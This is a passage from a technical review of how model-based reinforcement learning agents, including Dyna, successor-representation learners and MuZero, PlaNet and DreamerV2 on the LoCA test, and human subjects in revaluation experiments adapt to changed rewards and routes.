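4. Pick a state and an action, look up the recorded outcome, and apply the same Q-learning rule as if the step had just happened. Do this k times, then go back to the first step.

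If k is 0, this is plain Q-learning. Sutton calls the simulated part "relaxation planning". Each simulated step looks only one move ahead, but enough of them produce the same result as a deep search.

In a maze without chance events, the model can be a table with one outcome for each state and action. When a move fails, Dyna overwrites one entry, which is almost as simple as deleting a fact from a symbolic model. It must then still update the Q-values to reflect the change.

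On the two-route map, the Q-learner took 45 moves to reach G after the door closed. Suppose a Dyna-Q agent also deletes the move from c to G, from both its table and its model, and then uses its simulated steps to sweep through the six remaining entries of the short route. With α = 1 as before, nine sweeps, or 54 simulated steps, are enough to bring all six to their new true values. At ten simulated steps per move, the table is correct after six moves, and the agent reaches G by move 17 at the latest. The obsolete values still fall a little at a time, but mostly during the simulated steps between moves. Standard Dyna-Q would usually need longer, because it draws its simulated steps at random from everything it has recorded, which is 14 moves on this map.

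Dyna therefore does more computation so that it needs less experience. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, reports that in a maze that never changed, Q-learning needed 531,000 steps to reach an optimal policy and made one update per step. Dyna needed 62,000 steps but made 3,055,000 updates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that the extra computation is worthwhile as long as a simulated step uses few resources compared with a real one, even if the model is often wrong.

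### Three agents and a bonus

Dyna-AHC, the oldest of the three agents, is named after the adaptive heuristic critic, an earlier learning method. It keeps one table of estimates of how much reward each state leads to under its current policy, and a second table that stores the policy as a tendency to take each action in each state. The agent strengthens or weakens these tendencies after every real or simulated step. The other two agents use the Dyna-Q loop, which needs only the table of Q-values. Sutton calls the plain version Dyna-Q− (later authors write Dyna-Q) and the version with an exploration bonus Dyna-Q+.

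The bonus makes neglected actions more attractive. For each state and action, Dyna-Q+ counts the real steps n(s, a) since it last tried that action there, and it adds a term to the update:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\bigl[\,r+\kappa\sqrt{n(s,a)}+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

The constant κ scales the bonus. Because of the square root, the bonus doubles only when an action has gone untried for four times as long.

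Simulated steps spread the bonus backwards like any other reward. The bonus for a long-neglected action in a far corner raises the values of the states that lead to it, so the agent may cross the whole maze to try it. Both Dyna-Q agents can also simulate actions they have never taken. Until they learn otherwise, they assume that such an action earns nothing and leaves them where they are.

### The short path closes

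All three agents took ten simulated steps for every real one. In the blocking experiment, they had 1,000 steps to learn a short path from start to goal. Sutton then closed that path, opened a longer one, and let the agents continue for 2,000 more steps.

In results averaged over 50 runs, both Dyna-Q agents reliably found the other path after about 800 steps. Dyna-AHC earned almost no further reward, although it had a learned model and simulated as many steps as the others.

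Sutton does not explain the failure in detail, but a likely cause is that Dyna-AHC takes its simulated actions from its current policy, so after the change it mostly rehearsed the route it already preferred. The Dyna-Q agents chose simulated actions at random, so they kept re-evaluating the alternatives. Dyna-AHC also has to weaken an established tendency before its behaviour changes, whereas a Dyna-Q agent switches actions as soon as another action has a higher Q-value. Sutton concluded only that Dyna-Q seemed easier to adapt to changing environments, and called for a more thorough comparison.

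The 800 steps include the time the agents spent finding the new path, so they don't measure how long replanning took. The longer path opened when the short one closed, so no agent had a record of it. A planner whose map showed a wall at the new opening would have found no route and would also have had to explore. The agents ran into the blockage on their usual route, but they had to search for the opening.

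### A shortcut opens

In the shortcut experiment, the agents spent 3,000 steps in a maze with only a long path. A shorter path then opened, and the long one did not change. Only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut, while the other two agents kept earning reward at the old rate.

More simulation would not have helped the Dyna agents find the shortcut. *Worksheet 9* (2019), a university course handout, reprints a textbook version of the experiment, which explains that the model contained no shortcut, so the more the agent planned, the less likely it was to go and find one. In that version, occasional random moves were not enough either, because the agent would have had to make many of them in the right direction. The neural agent Dreamer later missed a shortcut across lava in a similar way.

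Dyna-Q+ learned the long path faster than the other agents, but it earned reward at a slightly lower rate before the shortcut opened because the bonus made it keep leaving the path to test other actions. In a maze that never changes, it would eventually fall behind Dyna-Q−. The best value of κ therefore depends on how often the world changes, which the agent does not know in advance. Sutton suggests that a second learning process could adjust κ.

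### The missing comparison

Every agent in the changing mazes had a model, so these experiments compare ways of using a model and cannot show how much faster Dyna recovers than plain Q-learning.

Sutton tested an agent without simulated steps only in a fixed maze of 6 by 9 cells, where Dyna-AHC had to learn a route from scratch. It generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip when it took 100 simulated steps per real step, but improved much more slowly without them.

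The textbook version also omits plain Q-learning from its graphs for the changing mazes, which show only Dyna-Q and Dyna-Q+. For a fixed maze, *Worksheet 9* reports that plain Q-learning took about 25 episodes to learn, compared with about five for Dyna-Q with five simulated steps per real step and three with 50. The graphs for the changing mazes also omit Dyna-AHC, which provides the clearest evidence that an agent can have a model and still fail to adapt.

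It is reasonable to infer from the fixed mazes and the arithmetic of the two-route map that Q-learning would also recover more slowly after a blockage. However, learning a first route is a different task from abandoning an old one, because an untrained table contains no false values to remove. Dyna-AHC was good at the first task and bad at the second.

### Values of places that do not exist

These mazes were small enough for a table to hold an exact model. In larger problems the model is usually a neural network, which generalises from the steps in its training data to similar ones. If moving west has changed the agent's position almost everywhere, the network may predict that it will also do so beside a wall, and that the agent will end up inside the wall.

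*Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2024) describes how such an error spreads. The agent never visits the position inside the wall, so the value stored for it is arbitrary. When the agent simulates a step into the wall, it uses this *hallucinated value* to update the value of the real state next to the wall.

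Borderworld, a grid of 42 by 42 cells, isolates the problem. The goal is in the centre, and a border of unreachable positions surrounds the grid. The agents' model is perfect except that it allows moves into the border, and all values start at 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a simulated step into the border gives that move a value of 0.9, while the best real route from the edge, about 20 moves long, is worth only about 0.135, so the agent tries to move into the border. The real step lowers the value of the move, but the next simulated step can raise it again, because the agent can never visit the border position and correct its value.

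Over 250,000 steps, the Dyna variants that updated the values of real states towards those of simulated states learned a little and then stalled. High values had spread from the border into the cells beside it, and the agents headed for those cells instead of the goal.

The paper's remedy is to run the model backwards. From a state the agent has visited, the model generates a possible previous state, then one before that. Each update's target is the sum of the simulated rewards along this chain and the value of the real state. The model may still generate impossible states, but the agent no longer uses their values to update those of real states. In Borderworld, agents that updated only towards real states collected far more reward.

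The same problem appeared when Aminmansour and colleagues trained models on 100,000 recorded steps and added no errors to them. They used three standard tasks: balancing a pole (Cartpole), catching falling objects (Catcher) and crossing a field of puddles (Puddleworld). In Catcher and Puddleworld, the three variants that updated towards simulated states did worse than plain Q-learning. All three include the Q-learning update on real steps, so the simulated steps must have caused the worse results. In Cartpole, however, most variants did better than Q-learning.

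Updating the model every 32 steps helped some variants, but those that updated towards simulated states still generally had no advantage over Q-learning. An agent that chases a false reward collects evidence that can correct the model, but the model can get worse in one region while it improves in another. Values that are falsely low are harder to correct, because they keep the agent away from the actions that would expose the error. A shortcut that the model records as a wall stays hidden for the same reason.

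### Simulated steps in recent systems

Simulated experience can still greatly reduce the real experience an agent needs when the model suits the task. *Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning Modeling and Control of Non-linear Dynamics* (2025) combines TD3, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, with SINDy, which fits short equations to recorded motion. When trained with 800 added simulated trajectories, the controller reached the required average reward in 180 episodes, sooner than with 400 or none. All three versions ended at nearly the same reward, so the model reduced the real experience needed but did not improve the final policy.

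Dyna-style methods have done badly in other tests. One widely used method, Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), uses a group of neural networks to simulate short continuations of real experience. A model-free learner called Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) then trains on a mixture of real and simulated steps. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) compared MBPO with SAC alone on two collections of simulated robots that use the same physics engine. MBPO learned faster than SAC on six tasks from OpenAI Gym. On six of the 15 harder tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, MBPO never improved on a random policy, while SAC began to improve at once. The two methods differ only in the simulated steps. A second Dyna-style method, built on a different learner, failed in the same way.

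They initially judged the gap to be fundamental. A year later, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, traced much of it to two details of the model:

- The networks learned to predict the next state and the reward together, without putting them on a common scale. Errors in the state dominated the training, and the predicted rewards collapsed towards zero. Since 95% of the training examples were simulated, the value function also learned that almost nothing earned a reward.
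- The networks predicted the change from one state to the next, which made their predictions much more uncertain on these tasks than predicting the next state directly.

With both details corrected, the method beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where MBPO had failed. Neither correction was enough alone. Two related methods that discount or reject uncertain predictions also failed on their test task until they received the same corrections. The two remaining failures were on a one-legged hopping robot, whose contact sensor jumps between values in a way the model represents poorly. Without the sensor, the corrected method matched SAC at standing but not at hopping.

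The tasks in these robot experiments stay the same throughout training. A change in dynamics would add a further difficulty, because 95% of the training examples would come from networks that had learned the old dynamics. Dyna agents also usually simulate only from states they have already visited. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says this can limit how well they cope with unfamiliar situations. If a change leads such an agent to states it has not visited, the agent has to gather real experience there before its simulated steps can help.

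## Changed rewards and changed routes in human experiments

Sutton's agents had both to find a new path and to change their behaviour. Psychologists separate the two with a *revaluation test*:

1. A subject learns a task from its starting point.
2. The subject then starts partway through the task and experiences a change in that later part only.
3. The experimenter returns the subject to the original start and records its choice before it gets any further feedback.

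In *reward revaluation* a payoff changes, and in *transition revaluation* a place or action leads somewhere new, as when a passage closes. A subject who immediately makes the new best choice at the start must have combined the new fact with stored knowledge of how the start leads to the changed part. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) traces this design to Edward Tolman's maze experiments with rats.

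A purely model-free learner fails the test however fast it learns, because it must travel from the start to the changed part before its values at the start can change. A model-based learner passes immediately, as does a Dyna agent that has had time for enough simulated steps. The LoCA test for neural agents is based on this design.

### Storing visits instead of values

An agent can pass part of the test without searching a model. *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced the *successor representation*, which describes each state by the states that tend to follow it. The original aim was better generalisation, since states that lead to similar futures should have similar descriptions.

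The representation is a table M with one row per state. The entry M(s, s′) is the number of visits to s′ that the agent expects after starting in s, with later visits discounted more. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under the agent's current policy, and let r list the reward in each state. *Reward Bases*, a paper on how animals could learn about several types of reward, derives the values by adding up the rewards expected now, one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on:

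$$V=r+\gamma Pr+\gamma^{2}P^{2}r+\dots=(I+\gamma P+\gamma^{2}P^{2}+\dots)\,r=Mr,\qquad M=(I-\gamma P)^{-1}$$

Here I is the identity matrix, and the last step is the formula for the sum of a geometric series. The agent can also learn M without knowing P. After each real step from s to s′, it adjusts every entry j in row s:

$$M(s,j)\leftarrow M(s,j)+\alpha\,\bigl[\,\mathbf{1}(s=j)+\gamma M(s',j)-M(s,j)\,\bigr]$$

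The term **1**(s = j) is 1 if s and j are the same state and 0 otherwise. The rule has the same form as a model-free value update, with visits in place of rewards.

### A toll, a closed door and a side room

On the two-route map, if an agent usually takes the short route, its row for S has entries of 1 for visits to S, 0.9 for a, 0.81 for b, 0.729 for c and 0.656 for G. With a reward of 1 at G, the short route is worth 0.656 and the long one 0.430. Both values are lower than before by a factor of 0.9 because the reward is now for being at G rather than for moving into it.

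Add a side room off the second place on the long route. Entering it ends the trip, and the agent's policy never does so. Now suppose the agent learns about one change on the spot, then starts again from S and compares the stored values of the two directions:

| Change | Short route, stored | Short route, true | Long way, stored | Long way, best possible | Choice at S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.430 | 0.430 | short, correct |
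| Toll of 0.5 at c | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.430 | 0.430 | long, correct |
| Door from c to G closes | 0.656 | 0 | 0.430 | 0.430 | short, wrong |
| Reward of 2 in the side room | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.430 | 1.458 | short, wrong |

The toll changes one number in r, and multiplying by M then updates the values of all states at once, whereas correcting one entry in a Q-table leaves the other entries unchanged.

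Closing the door changes M itself. Under the old policy, the agent would now push against the door forever, so in the row for S, the correct entry is 7.29 for c and 0 for G. But the agent has corrected only the row for c. With α = 1, each further walk along the old route corrects one more row, starting with b, so the correction spreads back as slowly as in model-free learning.

The agent fails more subtly with the reward in the side room. The stored 0.430 is still the correct value of the old policy, under which the agent walks past the room. But M contains no visits to the room from S, so the agent has no reason to change its policy. Psychologists call this case *policy revaluation*.

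Russek and colleagues propose two remedies. An agent that also stores one-step transitions can recompute M from them when it has to choose, or it can update M between choices by replaying past steps, much as Dyna updates its Q-values.

### Image sequences and castle rooms

The successor representation therefore predicts that people will adjust well to changed rewards but badly to changed transitions. Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested this prediction in two experiments in 2017.

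In the first experiment, 58 people whose data passed the attention and learning checks played games with two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. After learning both sequences, they saw only the middle and final images. In eight games the two final rewards had swapped, in another eight the middle images led to each other's endings, and in four control games nothing had changed. People then rated which of the two starting images they preferred. Both swaps reversed the correct answer, but preferences shifted significantly more after a reward swap than after a transition swap (t = 2.89, p < 0.01). They shifted far more after a transition swap than in the control games (t = 9.05). People took longest to answer after transition swaps.

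In the second experiment, online participants had to choose their way through the rooms of a castle. The first choice led to one of two middle rooms, and the second led to a room with a reward. Of 115 recruits, 27 failed to learn the original task in at least one condition, which left 88. They practised for 39 trials, experienced a change over nine trials that never began in the first room, and then made one test choice from that room.

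After a reward change, the odds of switching to the better first choice were about 2.2 times the odds after a transition change and about 1.9 times the odds after a policy revaluation, in which a room that people had learned to ignore became the most valuable. The odds after a transition change were still about ten times those in the control condition.

These results rule out several simple accounts. A purely model-free learner would have adjusted to none of the changes, and a purely model-based one would have adjusted to all of them equally well. A mixture of the two would still treat rewards and transitions alike, so it fails too. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, which uses the image task, notes that researchers had traditionally taken success in either condition as a sign of model-based learning. A pure successor representation also fails, since it would not adjust to changed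 transitions. Momennejad and colleagues got a good fit by combining it with model-based planning.

The policy condition was designed to test another possible explanation, that people plan with an ordinary model but learn new transitions more slowly than new rewards. In this condition people only had to learn a new reward, yet they did about as badly as after a transition change. This was good evidence for the successor account, though it depended on a single choice per person in each condition.

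### Detours on a hidden grid

A human version of Tolman's detour task gave people more chance to plan. In *The detour problem in a stochastic environment*, participants crossed a four-by-seven grid with invisible walls and penalties. They learned the grid over six unpaid blocks of 20 trips between random points. The experimenters then warned them in the instructions that an accident might block a route, and closed the best route on about a third of the test trips.

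The best detour could be longer than the next shortest path. In the first experiment, a person who met the blockage had to step back and choose between a short route with an expected score of 38.8 points and a longer one with an expected score of 48. The short route crossed a cell that usually lost people 75 points. Of 19 people, 17 reliably chose the longer route. In a harder grid with five routes, 27 of 36 people found the best detour, seven took the next best and two did not replan at all. When the start and goal varied from trip to trip, five of 32 people found the best routes when these were open but did not find the best detours when they were blocked. Some people also forgot where the walls were and bumped into them before finding the way round.

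The study fitted 12 models to the learning trips and used the same settings to predict the test trips. On the learning trips, a mixture of the successor representation and model-based planning was among the best models in all three experiments. On the test trips, model-based planning alone predicted behaviour best in the second experiment and clearly best in the third. The mixture failed because it was fitted to trips where nothing had changed, so nearly all its weight went to the successor representation. The paper suggests that a surprise might switch people to planning, but it did not test such a model.

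In the first experiment, a successor model that preferred short paths had the best overall score. At the blockage, however, it assigned a probability of 0.63 to continuing into the closed route and 0.08 to turning back, whereas the model-based learner assigned 0.03 to continuing. People can replan around an obstacle, but this task is a less strict test than the castle because participants met the blockage themselves on every affected trip, and in the first two experiments they met the same one up to 13 times.

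### Evidence since 2017

de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, tested 18 people in virtual reality and nine rats in a real maze of the same layout. Removing floor sections forced detours, and putting them back opened shortcuts. The layout changed 25 times, with ten trials on each version.

They then compared each path with the choices of three learning programs. The successor learner best fitted 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials, and the model-free learner fitted worst. The model-free learner tended to stay near the barrier that blocked its old route, as the Q-learner did on the two-route map. The model-based learner reached the goal most often, and on the first five trials of a new layout it beat both people and rats. The successor learner therefore fitted well partly because it made mistakes similar to theirs.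 But all three programs kept learning during the ten trials, so this experiment measures gradual relearning as well as immediate adjustment.

A much larger study, *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026), tested 520 people, half of them heavy drinkers, on a longer version of the castle task. Each person collected either cash in a virtual apartment or drinks in a virtual bar. Consistent with the 2017 result, the odds of a correct switch were about 25 times as high after a reward change as after a transition change. But contrary to the 2017 result, light drinkers in the apartment switched no more often after a transition change than in the control condition.

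But people did as well after policy revaluation as after an ordinary reward change, which the standard successor representation cannot explain:

| Learner or group | Changed reward | Changed transition | Changed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | fails | fails | fails |
| Standard successor representation | adjusts | fails | fails |
| Model-based | adjusts | adjusts | adjusts |
| People in the 2017 castle | often adjust | adjust less often | adjust less often |
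| People in the 2026 study | often adjust | seldom adjust | often adjust |

Musial and colleagues favour a successor representation based on random choices rather than a person's usual ones. Their participants had to take every path once at the beginning, which could have produced such a representation. On the two-route map, an agent whose M was based on random turns would predict some visits to the side room. A reward of 2 there would raise the stored value of the first place on the long route from 0.24 to 1.05. The first place on the short route is worth at most 0.729, its value to an agent that walks straight on to G, so the agent at S would now choose the long route.

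A model-based learner that is slow to learn transitions would produce the same pattern, so the old objection also becomes plausible again. Musial and colleagues think this explanation is less likely, partly because people answered fastest after transition changes, when a planner should have had the most to recompute. In 2017, however, people had answered slowest in that condition. The proposed test is to give people more practice with the changed transitions, which would help a slow model-based learner but not a successor learner that never returns to the start.

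Contrary to the study's hypothesis, heavy drinkers did not rely more on the successor strategy. Both groups adjusted less well to changed rewards in the bar than in the apartment.

### Successor features

The successor representation and its generalisations also have many uses in engineering, as Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) note in a review. A table with an entry for every pair of states is too large for most of these uses. *Successor features* replace the states with a short list of measurable properties of each step, such as energy used or parcels delivered. If φ is the list of features for a step and w holds the reward or cost of each, the reward is φ · w. For a policy π, the agent learns the discounted total of every feature that it expects after taking action a in state s:

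$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\varphi_{t}\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Bigr],\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot w$$

If a delivery company starts to charge more for energy, its robot can update the value of everything it knows how to do by changing one number in w. If nobody tells the robot the new prices, it can estimate them from experience. With ten features and exact rewards, ten sufficiently different steps are enough to determine them.

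Recalculating an old policy's values does not by itself improve the policy, so the agent stores several policies and their features. In each state it computes the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. If the features are accurate and can express the new reward exactly, the agent does at least as well as the best stored policy, and it can do better because it can follow different policies in different states.

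If the agent stores one policy for each route on the two-route map, this method handles the toll at c by changing a single weight. But when the door closes, the features of the short-route policy still include an arrival at G, so the agent at S chooses that policy over the long-route policy, whose features are still correct. The agent also misses the reward in the side room because neither policy goes there. To reach that reward from S, it would have to learn another policy or compute one from a model.

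## Testing MuZero, PlaNet and Dreamer on a local reward change

In 2020 Harm van Seijen and colleagues published Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), a test for reinforcement learning agents that is much like the revaluation test psychologists give people. MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2, three well-known neural agents with learned world models, failed it between 2020 and 2022. Later work found ways to make PlaNet and DreamerV2 pass.

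### Two end points and a one-way zone

A LoCA environment has two end points, T1 and T2. In the first phase, an agent receives a reward of 4 for reaching T1, 2 for reaching T2 and nothing for any other step. A small zone surrounds T1, and an agent that enters it cannot leave before the episode ends. Training episodes start at random places throughout the environment, so the agent can learn about both end points. The best policy is to head for T1 from most places.

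In the second phase the reward at T1 falls to 1, while T2 still pays 2. Every training episode now starts inside the zone, and the agent receives no signal that anything has changed. It can discover the new reward at T1, but it cannot leave the zone to visit T2. From time to time the experimenters pause its learning and test it from places across the environment. The best policy from most of these places now leads to T2.

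To pass, the agent must correct one reward, remember what it learned outside the zone, and use both to change its behaviour in places where it has had no new experience. A symbolic planner could do this by editing one number and searching again. A model-free learner fails, as it does in any revaluation test.

A small corridor shows what is involved. It has five places between the end points, in the order T2, A, B, C, D, Z, T1. Z is the zone, so the agent can move from D to Z but not back. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are:

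| Place | Phase 1 | Phase 2, correct | Phase 2, if the agent updates only Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.62 | 2.00 | 2.62 |
| B | 2.92 | 1.80 | 2.92 |
| C | 3.24 | 1.62 | 3.24 |
| D | 3.60 | 1.46 | 3.60 |
| Z | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose the agent has a correct model and looks one step ahead, but has updated only the value of Z. At D, moving to Z is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and moving to C is worth 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92, so it goes back to C. At C, the stored value of D is still the highest, so it keeps moving between C and D and never earns anything. A Q-learner that has practised only inside the zone still has the old value of 3.6 for the step from D to Z, so it walks to T1 and receives 1.

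To reach T2, the agent has to recompute the other four values. Five rounds of updates in the order D, C, B, A are enough, and none of these 20 updates requires a real step.

### From a score to a pass mark

The 2020 version of the test had a third phase, in which T1 still paid 1 but the agent could again start anywhere. Van Seijen and colleagues evaluated agents only in this phase. They started each test episode in a small area about midway between T1 and T2 and counted how often the agent reached the better end point within a time limit. The agent's "LoCA regret" was its total shortfall over the phase. An agent that headed for T2 from the first test had a regret of zero.

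Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, found several faults in this measure. The result depended on the starting area's position and the time limit. In an environment with chance events, even a perfect agent could have a regret above zero, because the best policy sometimes reaches the wrong end point. The size of the regret was also hard to interpret. Once an agent can revisit the whole environment, ordinary learning lets it recover, and better exploration or a better internal representation can speed up this recovery without planning.

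The 2022 version compares the agent's average return with that of the best policy, starts test episodes throughout the environment and tests the agent in every phase. An agent passes if it comes close to the best return in both Phase 1 and Phase 2. If it never does so in Phase 1, the test is inconclusive. Phase 3 is now an optional check of whether the agent can learn the new task at all, since some methods reduce their exploration or learning rate over time and can no longer adapt to any change.

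Because the new version only asks whether an agent adapts after sufficiently long training, it does not measure the cost of recovery.

### Three agents that learned equally fast

Good results on a fixed task do not predict a pass. Wan and colleagues showed this with three simple agents in a grid world, where each move had a 25% chance of going in a random direction. The agents stored their models and values in tables and updated one value per real step:

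| Agent | What the model predicts | Which value it updates | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mb-1-r | one step ahead | a random state | learns the best policy | adapts |
| mb-1-c | one step ahead | the current state | learns the best policy | fails |
| mb-2-r | two steps ahead | a random state | learns the best policy | fails |

All three learned at a similar rate during the 100,000 steps of Phase 1. During the 50,000 steps of Phase 2, only mb-1-r found the best policy. All three found it in Phase 3, when they could visit the whole grid again.

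The agent mb-1-c can learn the new reward correctly, but it updates only the value of its current location. In Phase 2 it is always in the zone, so values elsewhere don't change, as in the last column of the corridor table.

The failure of mb-2-r comes from its model, which predicts where the agent will be two steps after taking an action. The second step depends on the agent's policy, which outside the zone is still the policy of Phase 1. In the corridor, such a model would predict that a step from B towards T2 leads back to B, because the agent used to turn round at A. The reward at T2 would not appear in the prediction. The successor representation can make the same error, since the visits it stores also depend on an old policy.

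Wan and colleagues also tested Sarsa(λ), a model-free relative of Q-learning. It failed too, but it earned more in Phase 2 than mb-1-c and mb-2-r because it kept walking to T1 for a reward of 1, while the two model-based agents mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. A partial correction can therefore leave an agent with less reward than no correction would.

### MuZero and its stored targets

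MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program, plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games using a model it learned. The model predicts rewards and changes in an internal state, without reconstructing the screen image. Before each move, MuZero uses the model to examine sequences of actions through Monte Carlo tree search. It looks only a limited number of steps ahead and relies on a value network to estimate the reward beyond that point.

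Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on a LoCA version of Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. T1 was at the top of the hill and T2 at the bottom. MuZero's model gave it some advantage, but it did not adapt effectively to the lower reward at T1.

Wan and colleagues trace part of this failure to the way MuZero trains its value network. After each search, it stores an improved estimate of the current state's value in its replay buffer. It later trains the network on targets that combine n recorded rewards with one of these stored estimates:

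$$\text{target}_t=r_{t+1}+\gamma r_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{t+n}+\gamma^{n}v^{\text{stored}}_{t+n}$$

Every term on the right is fixed when MuZero records the trajectory. If that happened outside the zone in Phase 1, replaying the trajectory in Phase 2 gives the same target as before, however well the model now predicts the reward at T1. This has much the same effect as updating only the current state. A search that starts close to the zone may reach values that have changed, but one that starts further away ends at old values.

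### PlaNet and DreamerV2

PlaNet and DreamerV2, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learn world models from camera images. DreamerV2 trains a policy network, called the actor, and a value network on trajectories generated by its world model. It then chooses actions using the actor alone. PlaNet instead uses its world model to search for an action at every decision. In this experiment, it ran 25 rounds of search per decision, each with 4,000 candidate sequences of 50 actions, for a total of five million predicted steps.

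The LoCA task for these agents was a variant of Reacher, in which the agent turns two connected bars so that the tip touches a target. The two targets were in opposite corners, with a one-way boundary around the first. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and the agent earned a reward for every step it kept the tip on a target. DreamerV2 trained for a million steps in Phase 1 and half a million in Phase 2.

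Wan and colleagues tested two versions of each agent. One kept all its old data in the replay buffer when the reward changed. The other cleared the buffer and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement. This second version had to be told when the change occurred, which is information that agents don't normally get in LoCA.

Both versions of both agents failed to adapt in Phase 2. The agents that kept their old data also did badly in Phase 3, when they could visit both targets again. DreamerV2 kept going to the worse target even after much longer training.

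PlaNet's failure is more informative for the comparison with symbolic planners, because PlaNet has no old policy to unlearn and makes a new plan at every step. The same search had found the better target in Phase 1, and the reward predictions suggest that it was now working with a wrong model. A symbolic planner would have the same problem if nobody had deleted the closed door from its map.

### Old data that misleads and old data that the agent needs

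With the full buffer, DreamerV2's model predicted too high a reward at T1. With the cleared buffer, it predicted the new reward at T1 correctly, but its predictions for the rest of the environment were completely wrong.

A simple calculation shows why the first error matters. A network trained on a mixture of old and new examples tends to predict their average. If a share q of the examples at T1 come from Phase 1, the average reward is

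$$4q+1\cdot(1-q)=1+3q$$

This is below 2, the reward at T2, only if q is less than one third. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) found that DreamerV2 with a large buffer still predicted about 2.5 for T1 at the end of Phase 2. An equal mixture would give the same value, which is high enough to keep T1 looking better than T2.

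The buffer discards its oldest contents first, so a smaller one removes the old rewards sooner. But it also discards the examples from T2 and the rest of the environment, which the agent cannot replace in Phase 2. In the same experiments, DreamerV2 with a small buffer predicted the correct reward of about 1 at T1 but had completely forgotten the reward at T2. This catastrophic forgetting occurs because the network uses the same weights for all places, so training on the zone alone also changes its predictions elsewhere.

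Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues call this the interference-forgetting dilemma. With a large buffer, old data interferes with new data, and with a small one, the network forgets. No single size solves both problems for long. In a grid world with only 256 distinct states, agents with the two largest buffers came close to the best return early in Phase 2, when new examples outnumbered old ones at T1 and enough examples from elsewhere remained. Their performance then declined again.

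Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of Phase 1 data, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest buffer stored every step the agent had taken. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) point to another cause in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The agent samples its training examples at random from the whole buffer, so examples from T2 become rarer in each batch as data from the zone accumulates, even if the agent never deletes any.

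### Adaptive linear Dyna

Adaptive linear Dyna, the first method with function approximation to pass the 2022 test, uses no neural networks. It modifies a 2012 algorithm by Richard Sutton and colleagues that extends the original Dyna from tables to larger state spaces. Wan and colleagues tested it on Mountain Car, where two numbers, position and velocity, describe the state.

The method uses tile coding, which lays several overlapping grids over these two numbers. Each state activates one tile in each grid, and every prediction is the sum of the active tiles' weights. Learning about one state changes predictions only for states that share a tile with it, so practice in the zone leaves the model of distant places intact. The model also learns from each new step as it happens and does not replay old rewards.

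The method starts its simulated updates from states it has visited, which it stores in a *planning buffer*. This buffer has to be large, because states from the zone would soon fill a small one and the agent would stop updating values elsewhere. A large planning buffer does not cause the interference seen in DreamerV2, because it stores only states. The current model supplies the reward and the next state for each update, so even an update from a state recorded in Phase 1 uses the new reward.

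The 2012 algorithm failed in Phase 2 because it planned from artificial inputs, each with a single active tile, that do not match any real state. When it planned from real states instead, the agent came close to the best return in Phase 2. It also passed when 30% or 50% of the car's actions had random effects.

Wan and colleagues then replaced the sums of weights with neural networks and trained them from a replay buffer. They tried buffers of 300,000 and three million steps, and in some runs drew half of each batch from steps that had earned a reward. The larger buffer combined with the extra rewarded steps worked best, but the resulting policy in Phase 2 was still poor. With longer training, the model completely lost its estimate of the reward at T2. Tile coding is not a general solution, because the number of tiles grows exponentially with the number of variables and would be unmanageable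 for camera images.

### Forgetting only near the change

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues kept the neural networks and changed the rule for discarding data. Their *local forgetting* buffer, LoFo, discards an old example only when new examples arrive from the same neighbourhood. In Phase 2, new examples from T1 replace those with the old rewards, while the examples from T2 stay in the buffer because the agent collects no new ones nearby.

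The agent first has to learn which states are close together. It moves at random for a while and trains a network f that turns each state into a list of numbers. For a state s, the next state s′ and a set of other states s̄, the training minimises

$$\lVert f(s)-f(s')\rVert^{2}+\Bigl(\beta-\sum_{\bar s}\lVert f(s)-f(\bar s)\rVert^{2}\Bigr)^{2}$$

The first term pulls together states that are one action apart. The second pushes the other states away until their squared distances add up to about β, a positive constant. After this stage the network stays fixed. Whenever the agent adds an example to the buffer, it finds all stored examples within a set distance of the new one, and if there are too many, it deletes the oldest of them.

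A neural-network version of Dyna-Q failed LoCA with every size of ordinary buffer tested but passed with a LoFo buffer, both on Mountain Car and in the grid world. On Mountain Car, the LoFo buffer also held far fewer examples at the end of Phase 2, about 30,000 compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer. In the grid world it held about 25,600, an average of 100 for each distinct state.

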